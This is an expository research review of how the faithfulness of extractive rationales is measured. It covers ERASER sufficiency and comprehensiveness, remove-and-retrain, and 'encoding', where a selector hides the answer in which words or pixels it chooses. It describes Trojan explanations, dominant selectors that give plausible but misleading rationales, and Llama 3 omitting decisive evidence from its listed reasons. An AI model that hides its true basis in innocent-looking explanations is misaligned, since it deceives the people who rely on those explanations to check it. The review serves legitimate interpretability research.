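ERASER's averaged hard scores are still in regular use. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) applies them to language models with some attention layers removed. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025), *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) and the hate-speech detection study *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) use both the hard and soft versions. For text generation, where there is no single predicted label, *Noiser* (2025) adapts the soft scores, and Huang and Chan compare the model's probabilities for every possible next word.

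Other studies keep the names but change the calculation. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) divides the fall in probability by the probability on the full input. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses logarithms of probabilities and much shorter rationales, of one to five words or 1 to 5% of a long text. For the film review with probabilities of .90 and .60, comprehensiveness is .30 by ERASER's formula, .75 after Carton and colleagues' normalisation, .33 as a share of the full-input probability and .41 with natural logarithms. *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations for documents that combine text and images, starts from a blank input, restores features in order of importance and computes sufficiency from the whole curve of outputs.

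*Lost in Interpretation* (2026) applies both scores to passages that a language model copies from the input as evidence for its answer. It interprets good sufficiency with low comprehensiveness as a sign that the passage was enough to support the prediction but not necessary for it, because the model could have relied on other cues. But the review with "dull" and "tedious" produces the same pattern even if the classifier did use "dull". The scores show that the cited word was enough and that something else would have been enough too, but not which one the classifier relied on when both were present.

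## Why do some studies leave the sufficiency score out?

ERASER made the sufficiency score standard, but it is also the clearest example of a study that leaves the score out for some models. DeYoung and colleagues report sufficiency and comprehensiveness for classifiers that only assign weights to words, because these classifiers may still use the whole text. For models that select an extract and discard the rest, they report only predictive performance and agreement with human-marked rationales, because they regard these models as "inherently faithful", provided that the selector and predictor are independent.

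By "independent", DeYoung and colleagues probably mean that the selector and predictor are separate networks with their own parameters, since they use the word for the two BERT networks inside a jointly trained model. They cannot mean separate training, because that would justify leaving the scores out for only two of the four systems where they did so. Those two are pipelines, which train the selector first and the predictor afterwards. The other two are versions of Lei and colleagues' model, in which selector and predictor learn jointly. The argument for leaving the scores out holds as long as the predictor receives only the extract from the selector, whether or not the two share parameters.

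Without the two scores, DeYoung and colleagues' results tell us only how well the extracts agree with human rationales. On e-SNLI, adding human rationales to the joint model's training raised this agreement from .379 to .692 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predictive performance hardly changed (.903 and .917), and both versions count as inherently faithful. On MultiRC, training without human rationales failed and agreement was zero, but the model's macro F1 was still .648, against .655 with them, and the failed version also counts as inherently faithful. Agreement cannot replace the missing scores, because Carton and colleagues found that human rationales often have poor sufficiency themselves.

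### Why the score is empty

The sufficiency formula, m(x) − m(r), needs a model m that can process both the full text x and the rationale r, as an ordinary classifier can. A select-then-predict model has two parts with different inputs, so the tester has to decide what to run.

The obvious choice is the predictor, since the extract is supposed to explain its output. When the system processes a review, the predictor receives r. When the tester supplies the rationale alone, the predictor receives r again. Therefore

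sufficiency = g(r) − g(r) = 0

This is an identity, so it holds for every text, every selector (including one that picks words at random), and every predictor (including one that ignores its input).

The results in *UNIREX* (Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022) illustrate the identity. UNIREX trains a classifier and a rationale extractor to be accurate, faithful and plausible at once, and the paper compares it with FRESH and A2R on five datasets. FRESH and A2R both had a perfect sufficiency score of .000 on all five, even where they predicted poorly. On CoS-E, a set of commonsense questions with five answer options, their accuracy was 24.8% and 21.8%, close to the 20% that guessing would give, while classifiers with access to the full text reached about 64%. On MultiRC, A2R's macro F1 was 36.39 with no variation over three runs, as would be expected if it gave every item the same label.

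These zeros can distort a comparison. Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues rescale each score so that the best method gets 1 and the worst gets 0, then average sufficiency and comprehensiveness into one faithfulness score. On CoS-E, FRESH gets .09 for comprehensiveness and 1 for sufficiency, an average of .546. Almost all of that average comes from sufficiency, where FRESH's raw score is zero because it is a number subtracted from itself. One version of UNIREX averages .538, with an accuracy of 63.6% and a sufficiency score that its design did not guarantee.

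The tester could instead rerun the whole system, treating the extract as a new text. The selector picks a second extract, r′, from the first one, and the score is g(r) − g(r′). The score is zero if the selector keeps everything it chose before. But a selector that always keeps 20% of its input will reduce a 100-word review to 20 words, and those 20 words to four. Any fall in probability then comes from the selector's second choice, so the score doesn't measure how the predictor used the original 20 words.

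Another option is to give the full text and the extract to a separate classifier trained on full texts. The score then shows whether the extract is sufficient for that classifier, which took no part in the prediction. Running the predictor itself on the full text avoids the change of model, but gives it an input that it never receives in normal use.

The film review from the earlier sections shows how far the results can differ. The extract is "extraordinarily horrendous", and the predictor gives "negative" a probability of .98. Suppose it would give .95 for "horrendous" alone, .80 for the remark about wasting words, and .75 for all fourteen unselected words. Suppose also that a separate classifier gives "negative" a probability of .90 for the full review, .85 for the extract, and .60 for the remainder.

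| What the tester runs | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor alone | .98 − .98 = 0 | .98 − .75 = .23 |
| The selector and predictor again | .98 − .95 = .03 | .98 − .80 = .18 |
| A separate full-text classifier | .90 − .85 = .05 | .90 − .60 = .30 |

Published scores can therefore be hard to interpret. *Towards Faithful Explanations* (Yue, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports ERASER sufficiency scores of .22 and .38 for a plain select-then-predict model on two sets of film reviews. These scores cannot come from comparing the predictor's output on the extract with itself, because both would then be zero. But where the paper presents the scores, it does not state which model processed the full text. The paper's own method improves the scores to .07 and .11, but it trains the predictor partly on full texts, so the improvement may reflect a predictor that is more used to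 both kinds of input, as well as better extracts.

### Comprehensiveness for a predictor that never saw the rest

Comprehensiveness isn't automatically zero for a select-then-predict model, but it doesn't measure what the predictor used. In the earlier example of a review with both "dull" and "tedious", the score of 0 for "dull" didn't show which word an ordinary classifier relied on. If the selector in a select-then-predict model passed on only "dull", we know the predictor didn't use "tedious". The score is still 0, because the predictor would also have answered "negative" if it had received "tedious" instead.

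Rerunning the selector on the remainder has the same result. It selects "tedious" and passes it on, which shows that the review contains more evidence, not that the first extract was unfaithful.

A designer may still want extracts that include all the evidence in the text. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) describes how some systems enforce this by training the selector against a second predictor that works from the words left out. This training makes the extract more complete, but not a more accurate account of what the first predictor used, because that predictor works from the extract with or without it.

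Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues write that select-then-predict models guarantee sufficiency but not comprehensiveness. This is correct if sufficiency means the score on the predictor's own input. However, the extract may still contain too little information for the task, as the near-chance accuracy on CoS-E shows. Wiegreffe and colleagues also found that some reasoning tasks can't be done well from a rationale alone.

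### Deleted words and unfamiliar inputs

Researchers also distrust sufficiency scores because deleting most of a text creates an out-of-distribution input. With or without a selector, a classifier may change its answer because the input is unfamiliar rather than because it lost the evidence. Testing select-then-predict models is difficult because neither a full-text classifier nor a selector has learned from short extracts. The only way to calculate sufficiency for these models without unfamiliar inputs always gives a score of zero.

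Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the effect can be in images. They trained a classifier on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and it reached 76.68% accuracy. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each test image with a constant value, accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new classifiers from scratch on images altered in the same way, and these reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels was therefore enough for most of the correct answers, and the first classifier failed mainly because the altered images were unlike those it had been trained on.

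Their remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It ranks the pixels of every training and test image by estimated importance, replaces the top 10%, 30% or more, and trains new classifiers on the altered images. If the importance estimates are good, accuracy should fall quickly as more pixels are replaced. On three image datasets, several popular methods did no better than a random ranking. Two methods that combine many noisy estimates did much better.

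Retraining a model on inputs with features removed makes those inputs familiar, but it also changes the model. Hooker and colleagues defend ROAR, their retraining method, with an artificial dataset of sixteen features, only four of which carry information about the label. They removed those four last, which is the worst possible order. A linear model's accuracy fell quickly without retraining but held until 75% of the features were gone with retraining, which they count as a success for ROAR. But the same random noise runs through all sixteen features, and a linear model fitted to all of them can use the other twelve to cancel it. If the original model did so, it relied on those twelve features, and retraining concealed this by keeping accuracy high after they were removed.

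Hooker and colleagues add that when a model restricts which features are available at prediction time, the tester must mask the ignored features before retraining, or the new model might start using them. The predictor in a select-then-predict model ignores every unselected word. Once the tester has masked those words, removing the extract as well leaves an empty text, whatever the selector chose. ROAR therefore cannot provide a useful comprehensiveness test for these models.

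A better ROAR result is also not always evidence of a better explanation. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) altered importance maps without using the model or the data, so the changes could not add information about the model. The ROAR results often improved anyway. Song, Cha and Seo attribute this to a bias toward blurry maps, which they found on three image datasets.

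### Training the model on partial inputs

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, accept that unfamiliar inputs are a problem but reject Hooker and colleagues' account of it. They argue that when a given trained model's confidence falls after some words are replaced, the replacement is clearly the cause, because this is how that model responds to it. Asking how it would have responded if the inputs had been familiar means asking about a different model.

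Hase and colleagues' own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. On inputs unlike any in training, the model's output depends heavily on chance factors such as the network's random initial weights. Suppose a model learns to judge the sentiment of single words, and a tester "removes" a word by replacing it with a placeholder symbol. The model never learned anything about the placeholder, yet every importance score depends on the model's output for it. Hase and colleagues call such an explanation socially misaligned, Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations that convey a different kind of information from what people expect.

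They address the problem by training the model on partial texts so that it becomes familiar with them. For every text in a training batch, they add a copy with the same label that keeps a random 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the words. Over six datasets, this lowered accuracy on full texts by an average of 0.7 percentage points. Accuracy on texts with randomly removed words rose by up to 22.9 points.

Training models on partial texts also changed the scores. Hase and colleagues tested random search, which tries many random selections of words and keeps the one with the best score. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, its averaged sufficiency score (lower is better) rose from −1.5 points with ordinary models to 15.4 with models trained on partial texts. On BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about passages, its comprehensiveness score fell from 55.8 to 31.6. They attribute this to the search finding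 unfamiliar fragments, which can easily push an ordinary model to near certainty.

The ranking of methods can even depend on whether the models were trained on partial texts, so a study that uses only ordinary models can recommend the wrong method for the others. On SNLI, the search method Anchors had better sufficiency than LIME with ordinary models (11.9 against 20.0, where lower is better), but LIME was better with models trained on partial texts (27.1 against 31.0).

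This training makes the test fairer for the new model, but not for a classifier already in use. It also teaches the model to give the original label to fragments that may contain no evidence for it. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) object in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* that random masking gives no principled way to choose which features to hide or how many, and may hide the critical ones.

Sufficiency results also depend heavily on what replaces the removed parts of the input. Anchors looks for a small set of pixels that is enough to preserve a classifier's label. On images of handwritten digits, its selections preserved the label in 97.5% of cases when the other pixels changed only slightly, 91.1% when they took random values, and 16.1% when they were all set to zero. Some difference is legitimate, because slight changes are an easier test than random values. But setting the pixels to zero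 removes no more information than randomising them, and the success rate is 75 points lower.

### Omitting, keeping and replacing the scores

Whether most studies use the scores depends on what input the predictor receives. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, exclude select-then-predict models from their comparison because they want to explain an existing classifier, not build "inherently faithful classifiers". For the existing classifier, they use normalised sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Their method tries several importance methods on each text and chooses the rationale whose removal changes the output most. It has better comprehensiveness than any fixed method on all four datasets, but this is almost guaranteed, because it selects rationales by nearly the same measure. The sufficiency results are better evidence because the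 method does not optimise for sufficiency, and they were significantly better in 18 of 24 comparisons.

Jain and colleagues evaluated FRESH through its predictive performance and a small user study, and relied on its construction for faithfulness. Convention, as well as logic, supports this choice. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* describes rationale extraction as mainly concerned with rationales that people can interpret, whereas work on other interpretability methods often focuses on mathematical measures of faithfulness. Researchers in the first tradition have a customary set of results to report, which need not include sufficiency scores.

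Bassan and colleagues' own system does need the test. It produces a label and an extract together from the full input, so the model could ignore its own extract, and only an experiment can show whether the extract is enough. During training, a second pass keeps the extract, replaces everything else and penalises the model if its label changes. A further penalty discourages long extracts. When a placeholder replaced the unselected words, the label stayed the same for 98.1% of film reviews and 95.9% of sentence pairs. The extracts contained 29% and 39% of the words, respectively, and accuracy fell by less than one point on both datasets. These good scores are informative because the system could have scored badly. However, they apply only to placeholders, which were also used in training, and may not hold for other ways of removing words.

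Another solution is to keep the scores' names but calculate them differently. *Knowledge-Grounded Self-Rationalization via Extractive and Natural Language Explanations* (2021) measures sufficiency as the difference in accuracy between the original model on full inputs and a model retrained on the extracts alone. For comprehensiveness, it retrains the model on inputs with the extracts removed. It also compares both scores with those for randomly selected words.

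The design of a select-then-predict model does not determine its score on this version of sufficiency. For FRESH, the score corresponds to the performance lost when a model sees only the extracts instead of the full text, measured in macro F1 rather than accuracy. That loss describes a whole dataset and depends on what a newly trained model can learn from the extracts, so it cannot show whether the extract for one particular review is faithful.

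### What the identity does not settle

DeYoung and colleagues were right to leave out the sufficiency score for explain-then-predict models. When the predictor receives the same extract in both runs, the result is known in advance, and publishing it can only make the model look better. These models still need their faithfulness tested, because a sufficiency test they cannot fail provides no evidence about anything that varies between them.

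A user study by Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues shows one thing the guarantee misses. They trained a version of A2R on human-marked rationales, so that its extracts resembled the words people choose. The model's sufficiency score on a film-review dataset was .000, but when five annotators looked at 50 of the sentences with highlighted words and guessed the model's label, they were right 41.2% of the time, worse than a coin toss. In the sentence "bad beyond belief and ridiculous beyond description", the highlighted words were similar to those that people had marked, but the model's label was "positive", and the annotators gave the match between highlight and label the lowest possible rating.

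Other tests are still possible, and a model can fail them. A tester can check that the predictor receives only the selected words by holding the mask fixed, changing the unselected words and confirming that the output stays exactly the same. A system that computes features from the full text and then masks them would probably fail this test. The tester can also delete words within the extract to find out which ones mattered. If the probability of "negative" stays at .98 without "extraordinarily" but falls to .55 without "horrendous", the predictor depended mainly on "horrendous". These deletions can also create unfamiliar inputs, though the change is less drastic than cutting a whole review down to two words.

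Neither test shows why the selector chose those words. A selector could first predict the label itself and then choose words that signal it to the predictor, and it would still pass the fixed-mask test and have a perfect sufficiency score.

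## Can the choice of words carry the answer instead of the words?

It can, and a model that works this way is easy to describe. Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, construct one for sentiment classification:

1. An ordinary classifier reads the whole text and decides whether it is positive or negative.
2. The selector keeps the first word of the text if the classifier's decision was "positive", and the first two words if it was "negative".
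3. A predictor trains on these extracts until it reproduces the classifier's decisions.

The predictor only has to learn that one word means "positive" and two words mean "negative". For the review of the "extraordinarily horrendous" film, the classifier labels the text "negative", the selector sends the first two words, and the predictor outputs "negative" because it received two words. "Extraordinarily" and "horrendous" are the fourth and fifth words, so the predictor never receives them. The model is still as accurate as the full-text classifier inside it, except on one-word texts, where it cannot signal "negative".

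Every step of the exclusion argument holds for this model, and its sufficiency score is zero. But the classifier decided on "negative" from the whole text, not from the first two words of the review, and the extract gives no information about how. This is encoding, in which the choice of words conveys information about the answer beyond what the words themselves provide.

Anyone who read a few of these extracts would notice the problem. A separate full-text classifier would usually give them poor sufficiency scores too, because the opening words of a review seldom reveal its verdict. Zheng and colleagues therefore describe a version that is harder to detect. Using a fixed list of positive and negative words, its selector keeps the three most positive words in the text if the classifier predicted "positive" and the three most negative if it predicted "negative".

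Suppose a review calls the acting "brilliant", "moving" and "superb" and the plot "dull", "tedious" and "silly", and the classifier labels the review "negative" because of the director's name. The extract is then "dull", "tedious", "silly", which a reader would find convincing. If the classifier had labeled the review "positive", the extract would have been "brilliant", "moving", "superb", and the same reader would have found that convincing too.

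Engineers can also remove the separate classifier by training a single network to imitate the combined behaviour of the classifier and the selector, a procedure called distillation. The resulting model has one selector and one predictor, like any other select-then-predict model. Zheng and colleagues argue that a sufficiently flexible selector could also learn this behaviour in ordinary joint training, without anyone intending it. Longer extracts don't prevent this, because the selector can add all the relevant words to the one-word or two-word cue. The extra words make the extract look more reasonable, but the predictor can still rely on the cue alone.

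FRESH is similar because its extracts also come from a classifier that reads the full text, called the support model. Jain and colleagues also tried training a separate extractor to imitate the selections, a form of distillation, but this did not improve their results.

However, FRESH differs from the construction in ways that make a code less likely. It keeps a fixed share of each text, so the number of words cannot signal the label. Its predictor learns from the true labels, not from the support model's decisions. The selections are final before the predictor starts learning, so the selector cannot develop a code to suit the predictor. But the predictor can still adapt to the selector. If the support model happened to give most weight to the end of negative reviews and the beginning of positive ones, the predictor could learn to use that.

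### How much a mask can carry

The number of possible masks limits how much information the choice of words can carry. There are 4,845 ways to choose 4 words from a text of 20, and log₂ 4,845 is about 12.2, so the choice can carry about 12 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A label needs only one bit if it has two possible values, and about 3.3 if it has ten.

The unused capacity makes a code hard to spot. A selector could choose three of the four words as evidence and use only the last to signal the answer, taking it from the first half of the text for "positive" and the second half for "negative". Readers would have little reason to suspect a code, since three of the words would be good evidence and the last might be too.

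Requiring the chosen words to form an unbroken passage greatly reduces how much information the choice can carry, but it can still carry more than enough to encode the answer. A four-word passage can start at 17 places in a 20-word text, which gives about 4 bits. If 30% of a 730-word film review is kept as one passage, the passage can start at 512 places, which gives 9 bits.

A mask can also convey how confident the selector is. A selector that keeps at most one word out of 20 has 21 possible masks, including the empty one, which is enough to encode a probability from 0% to 100% in steps of five percentage points. A trained selector may not use this capacity, but the design doesn't prevent it.

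### Codes that do not need positions

The calculation assumes that the predictor has the positions of the selected words, as it does when dropped words are replaced with blanks. Some codes fail if the predictor receives only the selected words, joined together. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, which described the problem in 2019 as "degeneration", gives the example of a selector that keeps the first word of a text for one label and the last word for the other. This code fails without positions because the predictor cannot determine which end of the text the word came from.

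Zheng and colleagues' code still works, because removing the blanks doesn't change the number of selected words. A code can also rely on which words are selected. The 2019 paper suggests a selector that highlights a full stop for positive texts and a comma for negative ones. Unlike a code based on position, this kind needs particular words or symbols to be present, but most texts longer than a sentence or two contain both full stops and commas.

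Removing positions can also change the meaning of the selected words. If the selector keeps "not" from one sentence and "funny" from another, the predictor receives "not funny". For other kinds of data, positions are essential. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives the example of a patient's vital signs. A heart rate above 110 can occur in a healthy person, but a temperature of 110°F is almost always fatal, so the predictor's input has to identify the measurement.

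*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* also reports a possible case of a word-based code in a trained model. The researchers trained Lei and colleagues' model on short passages about the appearance of beers, with a penalty for extracts that exceeded three fragments or 20% of the words. The model tended to select colours. From a favourable passage about a beer with a "huge tan head" and "thick lacing", it selected only "dark-brown/black color". Most passages begin with the colour, so a colour word is nearly always available. The researchers suspect that the selector learned to signal "positive" with some colours and "negative" with others. The model's accuracy was 76.4%, against 82.3% for a classifier with the full passage.

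This evidence is only suggestive. Reviewers may prefer the look of dark beers, in which case the colour would be a weak but valid clue. The model's extract from an unfavourable passage included "really cloudy" as well as "yellow", and cloudiness is a genuine complaint.

### Why joint training can favour a code

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, prove that under certain conditions the best solution to a joint training problem selects almost nothing. They consider methods that train a selector and a predictor together to maximize the average of

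log p(y | selected features) − λ × R(mask)

The first term is the log probability that the predictor gives to the correct label, y. The second penalizes the size of the selection, with weight λ. A feature is one part of the input, such as a word or a pixel.

Their Lemma 1 applies under these conditions:

- The input fully determines the label, so there is no noise.
- There are at least as many features, D, as classes, K.
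- A special symbol replaces every unselected feature, so the predictor can tell which features the selector kept.
- The penalty R increases with every additional feature.
- The selector and predictor are flexible enough to represent the best solution, and training finds it.

The lemma states that the selector then keeps at most one feature of any input.

The proof constructs a code in which each class has its own mask. A flexible selector can work out the class by itself because the input determines the label. There are D masks that keep one feature and one that keeps none, so masks with at most one feature are enough for K classes whenever K is no greater than D. The predictor learns which mask stands for which class and gives the correct class a probability of 1, whatever the value of the selected feature. No solution can predict better, and any solution that keeps two or more features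 incurs a larger penalty. For sixteen-word film reviews with two labels, the selector could keep the first word of every positive review and nothing from a negative one.

The lemma limits how many features the selector keeps, but it doesn't imply that the selected feature is meaningless. If one word determines the label, a selector could keep that word and do equally well without encoding the label in its choice. The mask has to carry information when the evidence is spread over several features, because then no single feature is enough to predict the label perfectly.

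In practice, labels are noisy and training is imperfect, so the conditions rarely hold exactly. A further lemma extends the idea to noisy labels, where each mask represents a set of class probabilities instead of a single class. Lei and colleagues' training objective uses squared error instead of the logarithm, but it also rewards accuracy and penalizes every word kept, and nothing in it discourages encoding the answer in the choice of words.

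### One pixel per digit

Jethani and colleagues found a clear case of encoding in a model trained on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. The model used L2X ("learning to explain"), a method that trains a selector and a predictor jointly and lets the researcher fix the number of selected features. With just one pixel per image, L2X classified 96.0% of the test images correctly, compared with 97.8% for a model that received all 784 pixels.

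The brightness of one pixel cannot account for this result. If the selector always chose the same pixel, which could only be dark or light, the predictor could distinguish at most two of the ten digits and would be right about 20% of the time. The rest of the accuracy has to come from which pixel the selector chooses. There are 784 possible choices, which can carry 9.6 bits, and identifying a digit takes only 3.3.

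Jethani and colleagues then gave the same pixels to a model trained on random subsets of pixels, which could not have learned L2X's code. Its accuracy was 11.4%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. It had trained on subsets with about half the pixels, not on images with one visible pixel, so its accuracy may be slightly lower than a single pixel allows, but this cannot explain a drop of 85 points.

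Two other jointly trained models selected more pixels and encoded less of the answer in their selections. Their accuracy was about 93% with their own predictors, but 50% and 57% when the model trained on random subsets made predictions from the same selections. One of them sometimes encoded a 1 or a 7 by selecting a few pixels or none.

The same thing happened with chest X-rays, where the task was to tell enlarged hearts from normal ones. L2X's accuracy was 75.0% with its own predictor and 54.0% with the model trained on random subsets. About half the images showed enlarged hearts, so 54.0% is little better than guessing. A doctor given L2X's highlighted regions as the reason for a diagnosis would see little evidence of whether the heart was enlarged.

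Encoding can also occur when every selected feature is relevant. Jethani and colleagues describe patients with chest pain whose blood is tested for troponin, a sign of heart injury. Heart imaging is the best guide to a patient's risk of dying if troponin is abnormal, but a chest X-ray may be more useful if it is normal. A selector can use the troponin value to choose the appropriate image and pass on only that image. The predictor can then infer from the type of image whether troponin was abnormal, but a doctor would not see troponin in the explanation.

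Jethani and colleagues prove that under the same kind of training objective, the best solution always leaves out features like troponin, whose only role is to determine which other features matter. They tested this on artificial data with eleven features, one of which determined how the label depended on the rest. That feature mattered in every case, but three jointly trained methods selected it only 24% to 62% of the time. According to the proof, the methods should never have selected it. Jethani and colleagues attribute the difference to imperfect training and, for L2X, to limits that left room for an extra feature.

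### Traces of a code in text models

Jacovi and Goldberg looked for similar signals in models that classify text. They use the term "Trojan explanation" for an explanation that carries information in a way its readers would not expect, and describe three forms:

- The mask alone gives away the label, for example because the selector highlights the beginning of a text for one class and the end for another.
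- The selected words give it away through an arbitrary rule, such as commas for one class and full stops for another, or the number of capital letters.
- The selector signals a class by leaving out the evidence for all the others, so the predictor chooses it by default.

To test for the first form, they took the masks produced by three select-then-predict models and trained a new network to predict each model's decision from the mask's ones and zeros, without the words. The table gives the new network's accuracy in percent, with a dash where training failed.

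| Dataset | Chance | Lei and colleagues | Bastings and colleagues | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of sentences) | 50.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.2 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 50.0 | 69.1 | – | 54.2 |
| Elec (reviews of electronics) | 50.0 | 60.8 | – | 58.4 |
| AGNews (news topics) | 25.0 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 33.3 | 33.5 | – | 38.9 |
| 20News (newsgroup topics) | 5.0 | – | 9.5 | 11.1 |

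The masks predicted the decisions better than chance in almost every case. On IMDB, the positions of the highlights alone were enough to guess the decision of Lei and colleagues' model 69.1% of the time. FRESH's masks were less predictive on SST-2, IMDB, Elec and AGNews, as expected if joint training encourages models to encode decisions in the masks. But they were more predictive on Evidence Inference, and above chance on all six datasets, so masks can still reveal the decision when the components are trained separately.

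For the second form, Jacovi and Goldberg counted the words, capital letters, commas, full stops, dashes, brackets and a few other symbols in the extracts. They trained a classifier to predict the models' decisions from these counts alone, and compared it with one trained on the same counts from the full text. On IMDB, accuracy was 51.2% with counts from the full text, 57.8% with counts from Lei and colleagues' extracts, and 52.5% with counts from FRESH's. On AGNews, the figures were 41.4%, 46.8% and 43.3%. Counts from the extracts predicted the decisions better than counts from the full text for every model they could test, but usually by only a few points.

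Jacovi and Goldberg point out that these results show only that nothing guarantees the predictors ignore the signals, not that the predictors use them. A mask might also predict a decision for innocent reasons. Reviewers often put their verdict at the end, and its position could differ between good and bad reviews. A mask has one entry for every word, so it shows the length of the text, which may be related to the topic. The chance figures also assume that a model outputs all labels equally often. If a model labelled 54% of film reviews "positive", always guessing "positive" would give 54% accuracy without the mask, so FRESH's result on IMDB is weak evidence. Lei and colleagues' 69.1% is harder to attribute to these causes, but it still doesn't show what their predictor relies on.

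### A definition of encoding

In these examples, encoding is recognizable because the selected words or pixels look irrelevant or because the code is simple. Puli and colleagues give a general definition that requires neither. They compare the probability of the label given only the values of the selected features with its probability given both those values and the fact that the selector chose those features.

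Let v be a set of positions in the input, such as "the ninth word", and let x_v be the content at those positions. Let E_v be 1 if the selector chooses exactly the positions in v, and 0 otherwise. An explanation with content a at positions v encodes if the label y still depends on E_v once x_v is known to equal a. The extra information then makes a difference:

p(y | x_v = a, E_v = 1) ≠ p(y | x_v = a)

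The selector as a whole is encoding if such explanations occur with a probability above zero.

Puli and colleagues use short artificial reviews that make the definition easy to apply. One reads "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow. That is it." Others end instead with an instruction to swap the two adjectives, so that the first one describes the film. The task is to predict the opinion of the film. Suppose the two endings are equally common and each adjective is independently positive or negative with equal probability. A selector uses the ending to identify the adjective that describes the film, and keeps only that adjective.

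For the review above, the selector keeps "hollow". Suppose someone knows that the second adjective is "hollow" but not that the selector chose it. Half of such reviews have the plain ending, and all of these are negative about the film. In the other half the first adjective describes the film, and it is negative half the time. Therefore

p(negative | second adjective is "hollow") = ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = .75

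If the person also learns that the selector chose the second adjective, the ending must be the plain one, and the probability rises from .75 to 1. This change means the selector is encoding, because its choice conveys the content of the last sentence without showing it. If the selector kept the last sentence as well as the adjective, the selected words alone would give a probability of 1, and knowing that the selector chose them would add nothing.

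Puli and colleagues gave reviews like these to Llama 3, a language model, and asked it to predict the opinion and list the words that mattered. The prompt told it to include every word it had based its selection on. For more than 70% of the reviews, Llama 3 listed the adjective that described the film but left out the last sentence. Llama 3 had the whole review when it made its prediction, so it is not a select-then-predict model, but its extracts had the same gap as the selector's in the example.

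The definition concerns what the extract reveals about the label. Like Jacovi and Goldberg's experiments, it doesn't establish whether a predictor uses the extra information. But when a predictor is trained on the selector's extracts, training rewards using it. In the example, the predictor would learn to give "negative" a probability of 1 when it receives "hollow", because that matches the training data better than .75.

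The definition also covers selectors that seem to work properly. Suppose 80% of reviews with "dull" as the fourth word are negative, but this rises to 95% when a selector picks "dull" as the most important word. The selector is encoding, because its choice reflects the rest of the review, even though "dull" is fair evidence and nobody designed a code. The disguised selector of Zheng and colleagues meets the definition for the same reason. Selectors that always keep the first twenty words or choose words at random don't meet it, because their choices don't depend on the text.

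## If the selector is opaque, what does the extract explain?

An extract can mislead people even when every word in it is reasonable evidence and the predictor uses it as evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." An imaginary select-then-predict model wrongly labels the review negative and gives "disappointed" as the rationale, although its selector reacted to "Iran". In this example, "Iran" is a stronger sign of a negative label than "disappointed", since reviewers also write "not disappointed". But the selector has learned to imitate rationales marked by people, who avoid giving a country as the reason for a verdict, so it passes on "disappointed" instead. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would change the label to positive.

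Jacovi and Goldberg call this a dominant selector. It makes the decision itself, then selects words that will lead the predictor to the same decision. Anyone reading the extract would think the model had simply made a mistake about the word "disappointed".

The predictor cannot detect the problem. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 reviews with the word "disappointed", and 600 of them are negative. Of the 1,000, 200 mention Iran, and 180 of those are negative. A predictor that received "disappointed" from all 1,000 reviews would learn to give "negative" a probability of .60. But the selector passes on "disappointed" only from the 200 reviews that mention Iran, and picks other words from the rest, so the predictor learns a probability of .90. It would have learned the same probability from extracts that contained both "disappointed" and "Iran".

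This is encoding by Puli and colleagues' definition, because the selector's choice raises the probability from .60 to .90. But a reader would see no odd pattern of full stops or positions, and "disappointed" really is a sign of a negative review.

### Leaving out the feature that decides

The Iran model is imaginary, but joint training favours a closely related omission. As in the troponin example, the best solution leaves out features that only determine which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues call these control flow features. They prove the result in Lemma 2, which assumes that the label depends on the input through a decision tree. Control flow features appear only at the tree's branches, and each leaf computes the label's probabilities from its own distinct set of other features. The lemma also assumes that every additional selected feature increases the penalty.

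In the proof, the selector does the branching and passes on only the features needed at the leaf. Each leaf needs a different set of features, so the set identifies which leaf's rule the predictor should apply. Adding the branching feature would increase the penalty without improving the prediction.

In Jethani and colleagues' experiment with eleven artificial features, accuracy did not reveal the omission of a relevant feature. In one dataset, the label depended on the first two features if the eleventh was negative, and on the third to sixth otherwise. INVASE, a jointly trained method, selected the eleventh feature in only 41.1% of cases, yet it predicted 71.3% of labels correctly, slightly more than a method that always selected that feature (70.1%).

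*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) extends the result to cases where the leaves need not use different features. Its subject is "switch features", which affect the outcome only through the range their value falls in. For example, a café's profit might depend on sales of coffee and hot chocolate when the temperature is below 20°C, and on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea when it is warmer. Temperature matters every day, but a selector can leave it out on every warm day if the predictor learns that a missing temperature means warm weather. The predictions are just as good and the explanations are shorter, so this solution scores better on the training objective.

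A switch feature can therefore be missing from explanations at least as often as its value falls in its most common range. If 70% of days are warm, temperature can be missing from at least 70% of the explanations without any loss of accuracy. Joint training can reach this rate but doesn't have to. On three artificial datasets like those of Jethani and colleagues, where the two ranges are equally common, the rate is 50%. In practice, INVASE identified the switch feature in about 51% of cases and L2X in about 58%.

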